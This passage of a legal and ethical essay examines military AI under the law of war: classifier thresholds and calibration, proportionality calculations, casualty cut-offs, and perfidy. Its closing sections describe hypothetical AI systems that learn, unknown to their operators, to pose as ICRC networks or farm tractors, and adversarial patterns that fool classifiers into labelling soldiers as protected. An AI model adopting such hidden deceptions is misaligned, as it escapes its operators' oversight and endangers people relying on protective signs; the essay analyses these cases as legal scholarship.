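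Other scholars have proposed different minimums. Geoffrey Corn borrows tiers from American law on police searches: reasonable suspicion for ordinary military targets, probable cause for objects normally used by civilians, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who take part in the fighting. He would require something like clear and convincing proof for attacks on unconventional targets far from active hostilities. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces Haque's reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, partly because of conceptual and practical problems with relying on beliefs. This difference matters for machines because a program can calculate that the evidence favours one answer, but it is much harder to say whether a program can believe anything. Under Haque's test, a person may therefore still have to form the belief.

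Some people reject the trade-off at any threshold. Suppose an army knows that 96 of the 100 men in a compound are fighters and four are villagers the fighters have kidnapped. Each man's chance of being a fighter is 96 per cent, so a 95 per cent threshold would let a sniper shoot any of them without looking at him first. Many of us would think that the sniper still lacked a reason to shoot that particular man. Lieblich makes the same point in demanding that somebody consider the individual case.

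A defender of thresholds can reply that the sniper could easily look, and that Article 57 would require him to. The example is harder to answer if he cannot look. Haque's later version of his test helps with that case because it requires the evidence both to clearly favour one side and to have enough weight to justify forming a belief at all. A confidence score usually measures only how far the evidence favours an answer. A score of 96 per cent may rest on one old phone record or on a week of close observation, and the commander should treat the two differently.

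### When the score is wrong

All of this assumes that p is reliable, but a classifier's score is reliable only if it is well calibrated. Testers check calibration by grouping people with similar scores and counting how many in each group are actually fighters.

Good overall calibration can hide serious errors about one group. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 people a 95 per cent probability of being a fighter. Of these, 900 travel in trucks near the front, and 882 of them are fighters. The other 100 are men carrying long tools through fields, and 68 of them are fighters. The score is right overall, since 950 of the 1,000 are fighters, but the correct figure for the men in the fields is 68 per cent. A calibration test will reveal this only if the testers count those men separately.

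Counting a classifier's errors is difficult in war. After a strike, an army may have no access to the bodies and may disagree with a dead man's family about who he was. It learns even less about the people it did not flag. If it also records every adult man it kills as a fighter, its classifier will appear almost perfect and will be trained on its mistakes as if they were correct.

A score can also stop being accurate when conditions change. The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime because enemies hack them, feed them false signals and try to deceive them. Once fighters learn that the system flags men who travel in groups at night, they can travel alone by day. The people who still move in groups at night may be families leaving the town. Testers would need to keep measuring the system's accuracy after it enters service, including against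 opponents who are trying to fool it.

Sometimes the decisive evidence about a target's status never reaches those assessing it. On 28 February 2026, an American missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 170 people, most of them children. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Dangers of Hegseth's "Warfighter" Ethos*, reporting by the *New York Times* suggested that outdated intelligence had led to the misidentification of the school, which stood next to a military installation. Unnamed defence officials quoted in Recently Heard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* said that the US government had intelligence that the building had been converted from military use, but that it never reached the planners. If both accounts are right, the planners' record looked complete, and better analysis of it would not necessarily have given them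 a reason to question it.

Armies employ people to supply such reasons, and a presumption of civilian status protects fewer people when nobody does this work. US Central Command had a staff of 16 who worked on reducing civilian harm, partly by helping commanders understand daily life around a target. In a memo quoted in ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026), the command warned that cutting the programme would increase the "risk of target misidentification". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it anyway, though by August 2026 the Pentagon was considering a partial revival.

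### Civilians who take part in the fighting

A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack, but only "for such time" as he does so. The classifier in the town sorted people into fighters and civilians, but to decide whether a civilian has lost this protection, the army needs to know what he is doing, why, and whether he is doing it now.

Schmitt and Schauss describe someone digging a hole beside a road. He may be planting a bomb or repairing a drain, and the movements can be identical. They also describe an armed man walking towards an insurgent camp, who may be a member of the group or may carry a rifle because the area is lawless. As with the ICRC's weapons thief, the legal answer depends on a purpose that the video doesn't show. More video of the same kind may not help, although a record of where the digger got his equipment might.

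Timing is a separate problem because data about a person usually accumulate over weeks. Suppose phone records indicate a 90 per cent probability that the digger planted a bomb last month, but the probability that he is planting one today is only 30 per cent. If he is a civilian who occasionally takes part in hostilities, the 30 per cent figure applies, at least if last month's participation has ended. Lawyers disagree about how soon before an act a civilian loses protection and how soon afterwards he regains it.

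A man who belongs to an organised armed group may be a lawful target even on days when he does nothing. Lawyers disagree about which members this covers. Schmitt and Schauss, like the United States, think that an attacker may target any member. The ICRC's 2009 guidance limits this to members with a "continuous combat function", which would exclude someone who only keeps the accounts. Two armies could run the same software on the same man and properly reach opposite answers, because one has to estimate whether he is a member and the other whether he has a continuous combat function.

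Article 50(1) refers only to doubt about whether a person is a civilian, and there may be no doubt that the digger is one. The revised US manual closes this gap by forbidding an attack on someone presumed to be a civilian unless the available information indicates that he is taking a direct part in hostilities.

### Whether a system can notice that it should doubt

Engineers can design a classifier to withhold an answer when its score falls in a middle range, when the image differs too much from its training examples, or when several separately trained versions disagree. When it withholds an answer, no further judgement is needed about what to do, because the law requires that the person be treated as a civilian. Of the four rules, the presumption of civilian status is probably the easiest for such a classifier to apply.

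These methods detect unfamiliar or conflicting data, but the most dangerous cases may involve neither. A drainpipe on a man's shoulder can look just like the mortar tubes in the training set. Every version of the classifier may then give the same wrong answer with a high score. A farmer who lives nearby would doubt that answer because they know things the camera did not record. They would wonder why a mortar crew would carry its weapon upright across an open field, or remember that the spring floods had blocked the drains.

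Language models may do better here because their training text covers drains and floods as well as mortars. If the commander asks one what else the video of a suspected mortar could show, it will probably suggest a pipe. But it can also list innocent explanations for a man firing a machine gun, so the list alone shows little. A better test is whether the model's confidence that the person is a fighter falls when an innocent explanation becomes more plausible, and otherwise stays high.

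Researchers could test this with pairs of cases that both show the man, the object and the firing position. Only one case in each pair would include a report that he had collected the object from an arms store. If a system accounts for missing evidence, its confidence should be much lower without the report. Human analysts should take the same test, since people under pressure also fill gaps with what they expect to see.

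Setting the level of caution involves the same value choice as before. A system that does not classify anyone will never flag a civilian, but it is useless to the army. A decision support system could also help the commander question its list by showing the weakest point in the case against each person on it, and why others narrowly missed the threshold.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

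Whether a particular machine can judge status well enough is largely an empirical question. A convincing test would set the threshold beforehand, use people whose status investigators could establish independently, and include many whom the system did not flag. It would take place in the kind of area where the army planned to use the system, with an opposing team trying to deceive it. Experienced human teams would judge the same cases from the same information and in the same time.

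Testing a system in one setting requires a manageable sample. If 59 randomly chosen people flagged by the system all proved to be fighters, testers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in twenty of the people it flags in that setting are civilians. They would need another 59 to reach the same confidence about men carrying tools in fields, and a new sample after the enemy changed tactics. The results would support or undermine the use of that system in that place, but would not apply even to a neighbouring area.

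No such test could establish that 95 per cent is the right threshold. The legal part of the dispute would become clearer if states published the levels of certainty they require, or if courts ruled on an attack in which the attacker knew beforehand how likely the target was to be a civilian. Haque's objection would remain, because it is a moral judgement that killing a probable civilian is wrong even for a large gain, and no test could refute that.

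## Excessive civilian harm and whether the comparison can be calculated

Suppose better intelligence removes the doubt at the farmhouse. The sheet has gone from the window, the man belongs to the mortar crew, the mortar is firing again and four villagers are in the cellar. The mortar is a lawful target, but Article 51(5)(b) forbids the strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Armed forces already use computers to estimate much of the harm. Military advantage is harder to estimate, and deciding whether the harm is excessive may not be a calculation.

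This comparison should come late in planning because Article 57 requires feasible precautions regardless of the result. A commander who could easily wait for the family to leave does not need to ask whether four deaths would be excessive. A program that started with the comparison could allow avoidable deaths.

### Estimating civilian harm

The ICRC counts both the direct harm from an attack and the indirect effects that an attacker could reasonably foresee, however far away or long afterwards. A bomb on an electricity substation might kill nobody in the explosion but stop the pumps that supply a town with clean water.

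The US *Law of War Manual* is narrower and lets commanders leave out remote harm. They would count patients who die soon after a strike on a power plant cuts off their hospital, but not the jobs lost when a tank factory burns down. A cholera outbreak three weeks after the pumps stop falls between these examples. To forecast it, planners would need to know how many people depend on the pumps, how much fuel the backup generators have and how long repairs would take. Software that models power and water networks might make this forecast better than a staff officer. But if its designers modelled only the blast, its output will show zero deaths from dirty water, and that figure will look as precise as the others.

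The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) set out American policy on collateral damage estimation, the procedure that Schmitt and Thurnher saw no obstacle to automating. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, planners now use a later, classified edition, and compare the effects of different weapons to recommend ways of reducing the damage. A much simplified casualty estimate looks like this:

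expected casualties = area affected × people per unit of area × share of them harmed

Suppose a weapon would affect 1,000 square metres of an apartment block and harm half the people in that area. If a reference table gives ten people for that area by day and thirty at night, the estimate is five casualties by day and fifteen at night. Attacking by day would avoid ten expected casualties, and a planner can see that this is better without deciding what "excessive" means. However, the table gives an average for buildings of that type and cannot show whether a family is holding a wedding there. Such models also often leave out secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the basement.

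Planners can check these forecasts against results over many strikes. Defense Daily quotes an argument for correcting both overestimates, which would give commanders more freedom, and underestimates, which would protect civilians. But this checking requires reliable counts of the dead. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by American strikes in Yemen in 2025, while the monitoring group Airwars counted at least 258. If Airwars is right, a model calibrated to the Pentagon's figure would predict about 40 per cent too few deaths.

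Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which summarises that reporting, says the staff of the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from 40 to nine during 2025, and that military personnel now use two AI systems, Maven Smart System and AskSage, to assess the civilian environment. The scrapped database would have tracked incidents in which American forces harmed civilians. Software may well draft assessments faster, but engineers need such records to check whether the assessments are accurate.

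### Casualty cut-offs and who may approve a strike

A non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the highest number of expected civilian casualties that a commander at a given level may accept without a superior's approval. According to Defense Daily, these values came into wide use in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. A commander who expected a strike to exceed the value had to ask a higher authority, which could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander or the defence secretary. The values varied by campaign and target. Some were zero, and the value reported for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was thirty.

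A cut-off determines who can approve a strike, not whether the harm is excessive. Suppose a commander's cut-off is five expected civilian deaths. The commander has the authority to approve a strike that would probably kill three civilians to hit one rifleman, but that strike may well be unlawful. A strike that would probably kill eight to destroy a headquarters directing a major offensive has to go to a superior, who may lawfully approve it. An autonomous weapon that treated five as the legal limit could wrongly allow the first strike and rule out the second.

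As with limits on a weapon's area and duration, officers may come to treat the cut-off as the whole test, especially if software shows a green light for every strike below it.

The Pentagon removed these values from its doctrine in 2018. Defense Daily later reported that officials were discussing whether to bring them back or use a non-numerical alternative. American forces may still use numerical limits, because a commander could set one in classified orders for a particular campaign.

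*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how the civilian protection programme that Hegseth cut came from a 2022 strategy, which called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. Allam also reports, from interviews with more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, that the Trump administration lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. This has much the same effect as raising a cut-off, since fewer strikes reach a senior officer, but it doesn't change the legal meaning of "excessive".

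### Estimating military advantage

The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* explains that an attacker must also assess how much the military advantage is worth. Because the treaty requires the advantage to be concrete and direct, the ICRC counts only substantial and relatively close gains and excludes speculative ones.

An estimate of military advantage is much harder to check than an estimate of casualties. The advantage is the difference between what happened after the strike and what would have happened without it. If the infantry company clears the road an hour after the strike destroys the mortar, the strike may have saved the company half a day, or the mortar crew may have been about to run out of ammunition anyway. Simulations can help, but their results depend on assumptions about how the enemy would have behaved. Developers who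 want to train a machine to estimate military advantage will mostly have to use officers' opinions.

States also disagree about how much of an operation to include when measuring military advantage. The ICRC lists ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and Britain, that want commanders to measure the advantage from an attack "as a whole" rather than from isolated parts of it. The position in the US manual is similar. The ICRC accepts this approach for connected strikes, such as those on the radars of one air-defence system, but insists that the attack have definite limits.

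Suppose an air force plans to bomb five radars, and each strike is likely to kill four civilians. The staff score military advantage in points. Destroying one radar would be worth only one point because the other four would cover the gap, but destroying all five would open the airspace and be worth forty. If the staff assess each strike separately, they expect four deaths per point. Assessing the same five strikes together gives twenty deaths for forty points, or half a death per point, which is eight times lower.

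Somebody therefore has to tell the software which strikes count as one attack, and that choice may affect the result more than any error in the casualty model. They must also count the harm over the same strikes. Comparing the four deaths at one radar with all forty points would make the attack look five times better than it is. If the whole war counted as one attack, almost any number of deaths would seem small next to victory.

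### A worked example

In a simpler case, two civilians are certainly in a building and there is a 30 per cent chance that ten more are there. The strike would kill everyone inside. The expected number of civilian deaths is:

H = 2 + (0.3 × 10) = 5

The staff score the military advantage, A, at four. A program could then bar the strike if:

H > k × A

Here k is the amount of expected civilian harm that the program tolerates for each point of advantage. If k is 1, the limit is four and the program bars the strike. If k is 2, the limit is eight and the program allows it. The answer changes at 1.25, but nothing in the example shows whether k should be above or below that. Better surveillance could improve the 30 per cent estimate, and a better staff officer might revise the advantage score of four, but neither would show what k should be.

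The value of k also depends on how the staff score advantage. If they switch to a scale on which the same strike scores forty instead of four, k has to fall to a tenth to give the same answers. An army therefore cannot use an ally's k without also using the ally's scale, and two officers who use the same k but score advantage differently are applying different standards.

The expected figure of five is an average of two possible outcomes, a 70 per cent chance of killing two people and a 30 per cent chance of killing twelve. The treaty does not specify whether this risk is equivalent to five certain deaths. A cautious designer might bar any strike with a substantial chance of killing ten or more people, whatever the average. Rare bad outcomes can account for much of the harm. ProPublica reports that two strikes caused most of the 153 deaths that the Pentagon acknowledged in Yemen.

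If the commander can find out whether the ten people are there, the choice between the two values of k stops mattering:

| What the commander knows | Expected deaths | Result if k = 1 | Result if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten may be inside | 5 | Barred | Allowed |
| The ten are elsewhere | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| The ten are inside | 12 | Barred | Barred |

Any k from 0.5 up to just under 3 gives the same answers in the last two rows. Watching the door with a drone for an hour could help this decision more than a long argument about the meaning of "excessive". Machines could help a great deal in cases like this without making the value judgement. They could not help in the same way if five civilians were certainly inside, because there would be nothing left to find out and the two values of k would still give different answers.

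### A formal model of the rule

Some researchers have worked out what a program for the whole comparison would need. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, base their design on NATO's targeting procedure. They combine learning systems, which recognise the situation and predict results, with explicit legal tests that people can inspect, an approach they also took in a position paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. For each possible combination of target and weapon, the program would work roughly as follows:

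1. It discards options aimed at people or objects that nobody may attack.
2. It predicts what each remaining option could lead to and how likely each result is, leaving out results that have no reasonable chance of occurring.
3. It scores each result for military advantage and for the well-being of civilians.
4. It multiplies each score by the probability of the result and adds up the products to get an expected score.
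5. It applies the legal tests, including proportionality, and removes options that fall short of the commander's goals.
6. It ranks whatever is left by military advantage.

The proportionality test rejects an option if the harm is too high for the advantage. A coefficient, p, sets this limit, as k does in the worked example. Zurek and colleagues do not give p a value.

Other design choices also affect who dies. Suppose the programmers ignore any result with a probability below 5 per cent. The calculation would then leave out a 4 per cent chance of killing a hundred people, which amounts to four expected deaths. Another test selects the strike with the highest ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. It would choose a strike that scores twelve for military advantage and kills four civilians over one that scores four and kills two. If the smaller strike is enough for the commander's purpose,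 this choice is hard to reconcile with the duty in Article 57 to minimise incidental harm.

The same article requires attackers to choose, among targets offering a similar advantage, the one that endangers civilians least. The model's formula applies this test only when two options have equal scores. Scores with several decimal places will almost never be equal, so a working program would need a threshold for how close two scores must be to count as similar.

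Zurek and colleagues think the balancing is fairly easy to program and that the main difficulty is scoring the results. They write that every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but that it is unclear whether the death of a farmer is less grave than that of a health worker, or whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. A formula could produce the scores, or a program could learn them from results that human annotators have scored. They call this scoring the most controversial part of their approach. They suggest that a commander could do it instead, and leave open whether learning from human scores would amount to human control.

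A lawyer can see these choices and object to them, as with Arkin's governor. A commander can also use one part of the model alone, for instance to search for the least harmful weapon, and do the rest personally. But the model does not show that a program can decide what is excessive, because a person has to supply that answer as a number.

### What past decisions would teach a machine

An engineer might try to estimate the missing number, k, from past decisions. If officers approved a strike with five expected deaths and an advantage of four, their k was at least 1.25. If they refused a strike with the same advantage but twelve expected deaths, their k was below 3. From thousands of such decisions, a program could narrow the range considerably, or learn a pattern too complicated for a single coefficient.

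A program trained on past strike decisions would learn what officers did, which may differ from what the law allows. Some of the approved strikes may have been unlawful. Officers may have refused others for reasons unrelated to the law, such as a shortage of bombs or a minister's visit. Staff may have dropped the worst proposals before any commander saw them, leaving no record of those refusals. If the decisions come from a campaign with permissive limits, such as those reported in Gaza, the program will learn to treat those limits as normal.

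If the program recommends a borderline strike and a busy commander approves it, that approval could go into the next set of training data as evidence that commanders find such strikes acceptable. After several rounds, the program may be learning mainly from its own recommendations.

Court judgments would be a better source, but courts have rarely convicted anyone solely for a disproportionate attack. The International Criminal Court's statute also makes such an attack a war crime only if the harm would be "clearly excessive". Even a complete set of criminal judgments would therefore show which attacks are clearly excessive, but not the point at which harm becomes excessive.

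Engineers would also have to choose which casualty figure to train on. If the staff reasonably expected two deaths and the strike killed nine, investigators must judge the commander by the expected figure, under the rule against hindsight described in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019). A program trained to assess excessiveness from actual deaths would count unforeseeable deaths against commanders, but training only on expected deaths would leave no way to detect estimates that were too low. The sensible course is to train the casualty model on actual deaths and to judge the decision on what the commander could have expected.

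Woodcock, a legal scholar whose later work includes the thesis *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), thinks trying to calculate proportionality is misconceived. She distinguishes software that supplies information for a proportionality assessment from software that recommends an answer, and considers the second kind unfit for its purpose. She argues that a learning system judges a strike by how well it fits patterns in earlier data, but the law requires someone to judge each strike on its own facts. The system also works with quantities, although harm and advantage have no common measure. And it cannot appreciate the value of a human life as people can, because it is neither sentient nor mortal.

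Her argument about context, like the ICRC's objection to formulas, is weaker against a language model, which can read a four-page description of the farmhouse. The model could still base its judgement on something irrelevant, such as the wording of the report, whereas an officer would know what matters and why. Testers could look for these mistakes by changing one detail at a time.

Woodcock has a more general objection that better tests would not answer. She thinks that asking whether machines comply with the law "better" than soldiers treats the law as if it were only about results. She argues that the law, by using a vague standard, also demands a certain quality of decision-making from commanders, based on training and experience they share with other officers. Her argument, like the claim that Article 57 puts its duties on people, does not show that a person will decide well. Woodcock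 does not oppose studying the subject mathematically, and the University of Amsterdam lists her as a co-author, with Zurek and others, of a 2022 paper on computational models of proportionality.

Her worries about software that only supplies information are more practical and concern its reliability, bias and opacity. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) raises related concerns about how these systems affect human thinking and accountability. A commander who sees "five expected deaths" on a screen may not know that the model left out the water supply, and will then weigh the wrong harm, even after careful thought.

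### How far human experts agree

All this assumes that human judgement is a good standard for machines to meet. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption by experiment in *Unreliable Protection*. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, they questioned 234 military officers, 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, and laypeople. Participants were given dilemmas about how many civilians an attacker may kill as a side effect of hitting a lawful military target.

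De Wijze and colleagues tested whether experts gave similar answers to the same case, whether answers changed when something relevant changed, and whether answers resisted bias. The academics and officers, unlike the laypeople, responded well to relevant changes, but neither expert group reached reasonable agreement. The researchers concluded that the rule may not protect civilians reliably even when armies try to follow it.

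The experts responded consistently to relevant facts, which they would not have done if they had answered at random. They seem to understand which way each fact should move the answer but disagree about what the answer should be. In terms of the worked example, they know that more deaths count against a strike and more advantage counts for it, but each has a different k.

One could conclude that people have no advantage over machines here. If two experts can set very different limits for the same strike, civilians' lives depend on which officer is on duty. A program would at least treat the same case the same way every time. If its answer fell within the range of expert answers, critics could not easily call it wrong.

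This conclusion goes too far. The experts passed the test of sensitivity, and a machine would have to pass it too to be considered their equal. Consistency can also do harm. If ten commanders use ten different standards, the most permissive one applies to about a tenth of the strikes, but it would apply to all of them if every drone ran a program with that standard. Unlike people answering a questionnaire, commanders can normally consult lawyers and argue with their staff, and some strikes need approval from above. Discussion might bring their answers closer together, although it might also spread one senior officer's opinion.

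The opposite conclusion is that a machine has nothing correct to learn. If experts cannot agree, no set of labelled examples can contain the right answers, and a program trained on them would only imitate some mixture of opinions. An invented example shows how arbitrary the mixture could be. Suppose ten experts give these as the most civilian deaths they would accept to destroy a certain headquarters:

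0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 15, 25, 50

A common training method penalises a program by the square of its error, which pushes its answer towards the average, here 11.9. Another penalises the size of the error, which pushes the answer towards the median, here 6.5. If a strike would probably kill ten civilians, the first program would approve it and the second would reject it. Only four of the ten experts would accept that strike. The choice of training method would therefore decide whether the strike is approved, though the engineer who made that choice might have thought of it as a technical detail.

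But the experts' answers were sensitive to relevant facts, which suggests that a machine could learn from them to rank strikes, so that it never preferred an option with more civilian deaths and no extra advantage. It could probably also learn to recognise extreme cases, if experts agree on those. It could not, however, use such data to learn a single correct limit for the cases in between.

The disagreement therefore weakens both the claim that officers have a skill that reliably finds the right answer and the claim that engineers could extract such a skill from officers' decisions. In *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article on the philosophical side of the experiment, three members of the team doubt that experts can offer practical guidance on these dilemmas. They suggest approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person acting. We might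 then ask whether the commander cared about the villagers and took the decision seriously. This may appeal to supporters of human judgement, since a program has no character to assess. But two conscientious commanders could still disagree about whether to bomb the people in the cellar, so the approach may offer those people less reassurance.

### The reasonable commander and values with no common unit

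The law has always allowed for some disagreement about whether civilian harm is excessive. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to value military advantage and civilian harm in the same way, and that even commanders would not always agree in close cases. It recommended leaving the valuation to the "reasonable military commander". This standard is partly objective, because a commander's sincere judgement can still be unreasonable.

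As with the weapon that failed near farmers, a reasonable commander has to take account of test results. If a casualty model usually predicts half the true number of deaths and its prediction for an attack is five, the commander should expect ten. It may also become unreasonable to ignore a well-tested model that shows people in a building the staff believed to be empty.

The remaining difficulty is that lives and military advantage have no common unit, which philosophers call incommensurability. Some comparisons are still easy. Almost anyone can see that killing a hundred villagers to destroy one truck is excessive, and that breaking a farmhouse window to stop a mortar is not. Cases between these extremes are harder. Suppose an officer cannot say whether silencing the mortar is worth four civilian lives. If the two sides were exactly equal on a single scale, reducing the deaths to three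 should justify the strike, but many officers would be just as torn over three. Raz, the legal philosopher who wrote about orders, treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurable values.

A program with a single k cannot leave a case undecided in this way. It allows every strike on one side of its boundary and bars every strike on the other, even when two strikes differ by only a hundredth of an expected death. Engineers could instead give it two coefficients, so that it raises no objection when expected deaths are below 0.5 times the advantage, bars strikes when they are above 3 times the advantage, and treats everything between as undecided. With an advantage of four, expected harm of between two and twelve deaths would be undecided, including the five in the worked example.

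Choosing 0.5 and 3 would still be a value judgement, though people might find it easier to agree on two outer limits than on one boundary. Researchers could test this by asking experts to mark the strikes they consider plainly lawful or plainly excessive. If even those answers varied widely, the undecided range would have to be so wide that the program could classify few strikes. A decision support system could pass the undecided strikes to a commander. An unsupervised autonomous weapon would have to hold fire, and an army that wanted it to attack in those cases would have to narrow the range.

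## Perfidy and trust in protective signs

The calculations at the farmhouse assumed that the white sheet had gone from the window. If it is still hanging there, the commander has to decide whether to trust it, and the fighters at the other farm have given good reason not to. Soldiers can safely respect white flags only while most of them are genuine, and each false one makes it more dangerous to wave a genuine one. The negotiators of AP I had only people in mind as senders and readers of these signs, but armies could now use machines to send false signs and may also rely on machines to read enemy soldiers' signs.

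### What makes a deception perfidious

A deception breaks Article 37 of AP I only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It invites an adversary to believe that the law of war protects someone. This may be the deceiver, whom the adversary would have to spare, or the adversary himself, for example when he comes to talks under a flag of truce.
- The deceiver intends to betray that belief.
- The deceiver kills, injures or captures an adversary by this means.

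The fighters who pretended to surrender and then shot the soldiers coming to accept it met all three conditions. A false radio message that the road is clear may also get soldiers killed, but it is a lawful ruse because it does not concern anyone's legal protection.

Price (2020) notes that lawyers generally regard AP I's definition as customary law, but states disagree about whether the ban on perfidy covers capture. According to CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, part of an online guide to cyber law, the US manual suggests that a false claim to protection may be lawful if the aim is only capture, whereas the ICRC's study of customary law includes capture in the ban. The International Criminal Court's version of the crime covers only killing and wounding, as a commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network explains. Almost no government condemned the Colombian soldiers who posed as aid workers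 in 2008 to free a group of hostages and captured two guerrillas in the process.

One of those soldiers wore a red cross, which breaks a separate rule. Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross and similar emblems even when there is no victim, so a crew breaks it by painting a red cross on a tank that never fires. An attack can break both this rule and the ban on perfidy. *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* discusses a bomber in Afghanistan who used an ambulance to get past a police checkpoint in 2011, and argues that the ban on perfidy also applies to wars within a state.

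### When a machine learns the trick

*Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Kwik and Wiese, Lieber Institute, 2025) describes a hypothetical program that defends a military computer network. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and repeats those that score well. They reward it for keeping successful attacks low. The program can set up decoys, such as fake servers that waste an intruder's time. If its data show that hackers attack the ICRC's systems less often, it may learn to make the military network look like the ICRC's without its operators' knowledge.

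The scenario Kwik and Wiese describe is hypothetical but plausible, because it needs only abilities that developers deliberately give such programs. In their view, improper use of the red cross emblem breaks the law whether or not anyone intended or foresaw it. It is less clear what counts as an emblem online. A red cross displayed on a web page probably does, but an internet address might not. They think a program may lawfully pose as an ordinary civilian network purely for defence, since this is closer to camouflage.

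Perfidy requires intent. Suppose an army trains a ground robot in simulation to approach enemy positions and fire. The robot learns to drive slowly along the edges of fields, as a tractor would, because the simulated defenders do not shoot at tractors. In its first real battle, it kills a soldier who mistook it for a farm vehicle.

In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, White, Kwik and Velenczei (2026) look for intent in the people who design, deploy or direct a system. They leave open what the law should do when nobody intended the deception, so the robot's first killing may not be perfidy. But the army will probably examine the robot's records afterwards. If an officer learns how the robot got so close and sends it out again because the trick works, that officer seems to have the intent to betray. White and colleagues also warn that a state could pass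 off a deliberate trick as an accident of training. To check, investigators would need access to the system and its design records.

Some tricks that look similar are lawful. If the robot lies still as though a shell had disabled it, it abuses no protection, because the law does not protect broken machines. If it raises a white flag, however, the enemy may think that people inside are surrendering.

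Kwik and Wiese suggest further human-guided training to limit which signs and internet addresses a program may imitate, though they expect technical difficulties. A list of forbidden disguises would stop the robot from displaying a red cross, but it would prevent the tractor trick only if somebody had thought to include tractors. No list could include every signal like the one White and colleagues describe, which sounds like random noise to people but which the enemy's software identifies as a medical convoy.

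Developers could instead test each tactic against two sets of simulated defenders, one that respects protected status and one that shoots at everything. Suppose the robot reaches its target in 80 of 100 runs against the defenders who respect the law, but in only 15 of 100 against the others. That gap would show that the tactic depends on the enemy's restraint. A robot hidden under a camouflage net should do about equally well against both. A lawyer would still have to examine the tactics with large gaps to decide whether they are perfidious, since a real ambulance would also survive more often among defenders who respect the law.

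### Hiding a tank and making it look like an ambulance

In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle that people could plainly recognise as a turtle but Google's image classifier labelled a rifle, with about 90 per cent confidence. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) discusses such objects as countermeasures against military AI. Their designers choose a label and adjust a pattern until the classifier gives that label a high score. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) observe that until recently hardly anyone had taken seriously the possibility of such deliberate attacks on autonomous weapons.

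A tank crew could use such a pattern in different ways:

| What the crew puts on the tank | Output of the enemy's classifier | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern that hides the tank | No vehicle | A lawful ruse, like camouflage |
| A pattern without an emblem that resembles an ambulance only to the classifier | Ambulance | Disputed if the crew then kills someone |
| A painted red cross | Ambulance | Misuse of the emblem, and also perfidy if the crew uses it to kill someone |

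Kwik makes the same comparison with soldiers. A patch that makes them invisible to a weapon may be no different from camouflage, but one that makes the weapon label them "civilian" or "ICRC personnel" might be a modern form of perfidy, even though the weapon holds fire in both cases.

The deceivers may not know which of these they have done. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik imagines soldiers whose patterned sunglasses stop an enemy's autonomous tank from shooting at them. The software labels them as ICRC staff, but they cannot see its output and know only that the glasses work. Kwik thinks intent to abuse the law is easier to prove when the designer chose the protected label. This is reasonable, but it gives armies a motive to avoid finding out which label their designs produce. A court could reduce that motive by treating an officer who suspected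 the truth and avoided checking as one who knew it.

Patterns can also make a weapon shoot when it should not. In another of Kwik's examples, an army hands out turtle figurines in an occupied town so that the occupier's sentry guns will mistake the townspeople for gunmen. This isn't perfidy, because nobody has abused a legal protection. Kwik considers it an attack on civilians by the army that handed out the turtles. If that army had wanted the guns only to waste ammunition, he would ask whether it could foresee that civilians would die. The occupier would still have a duty to monitor its guns and step in when something went wrong.

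A pattern might instead make a surveillance system falsely report dozens of civilians on the roof of a headquarters, so that a strike appears excessive. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not the crime of using human shields, because it puts no civilians in danger.

Deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, raise fewer new questions because they usually deceive people. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Such a video is probably lawful misinformation, because it misleads soldiers about their orders. A fake ceasefire announcement, made to draw soldiers into the open and shoot them, would be much closer to perfidy, because the soldiers would believe the other side had bound itself not to attack.

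### Whose confidence the deceiver betrays

Article 37 refers to the "confidence of an adversary" and to leading "him to believe" something. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, concluded that perfidy requires someone capable of subjective reliance, which AI is not. Kwik (2024) also preferred this view, reasoning that machines only execute their programming and so cannot be fooled. He thought the case for perfidy was stronger if a human operator called off a strike because of the false label, since the trick would then have deceived a person.

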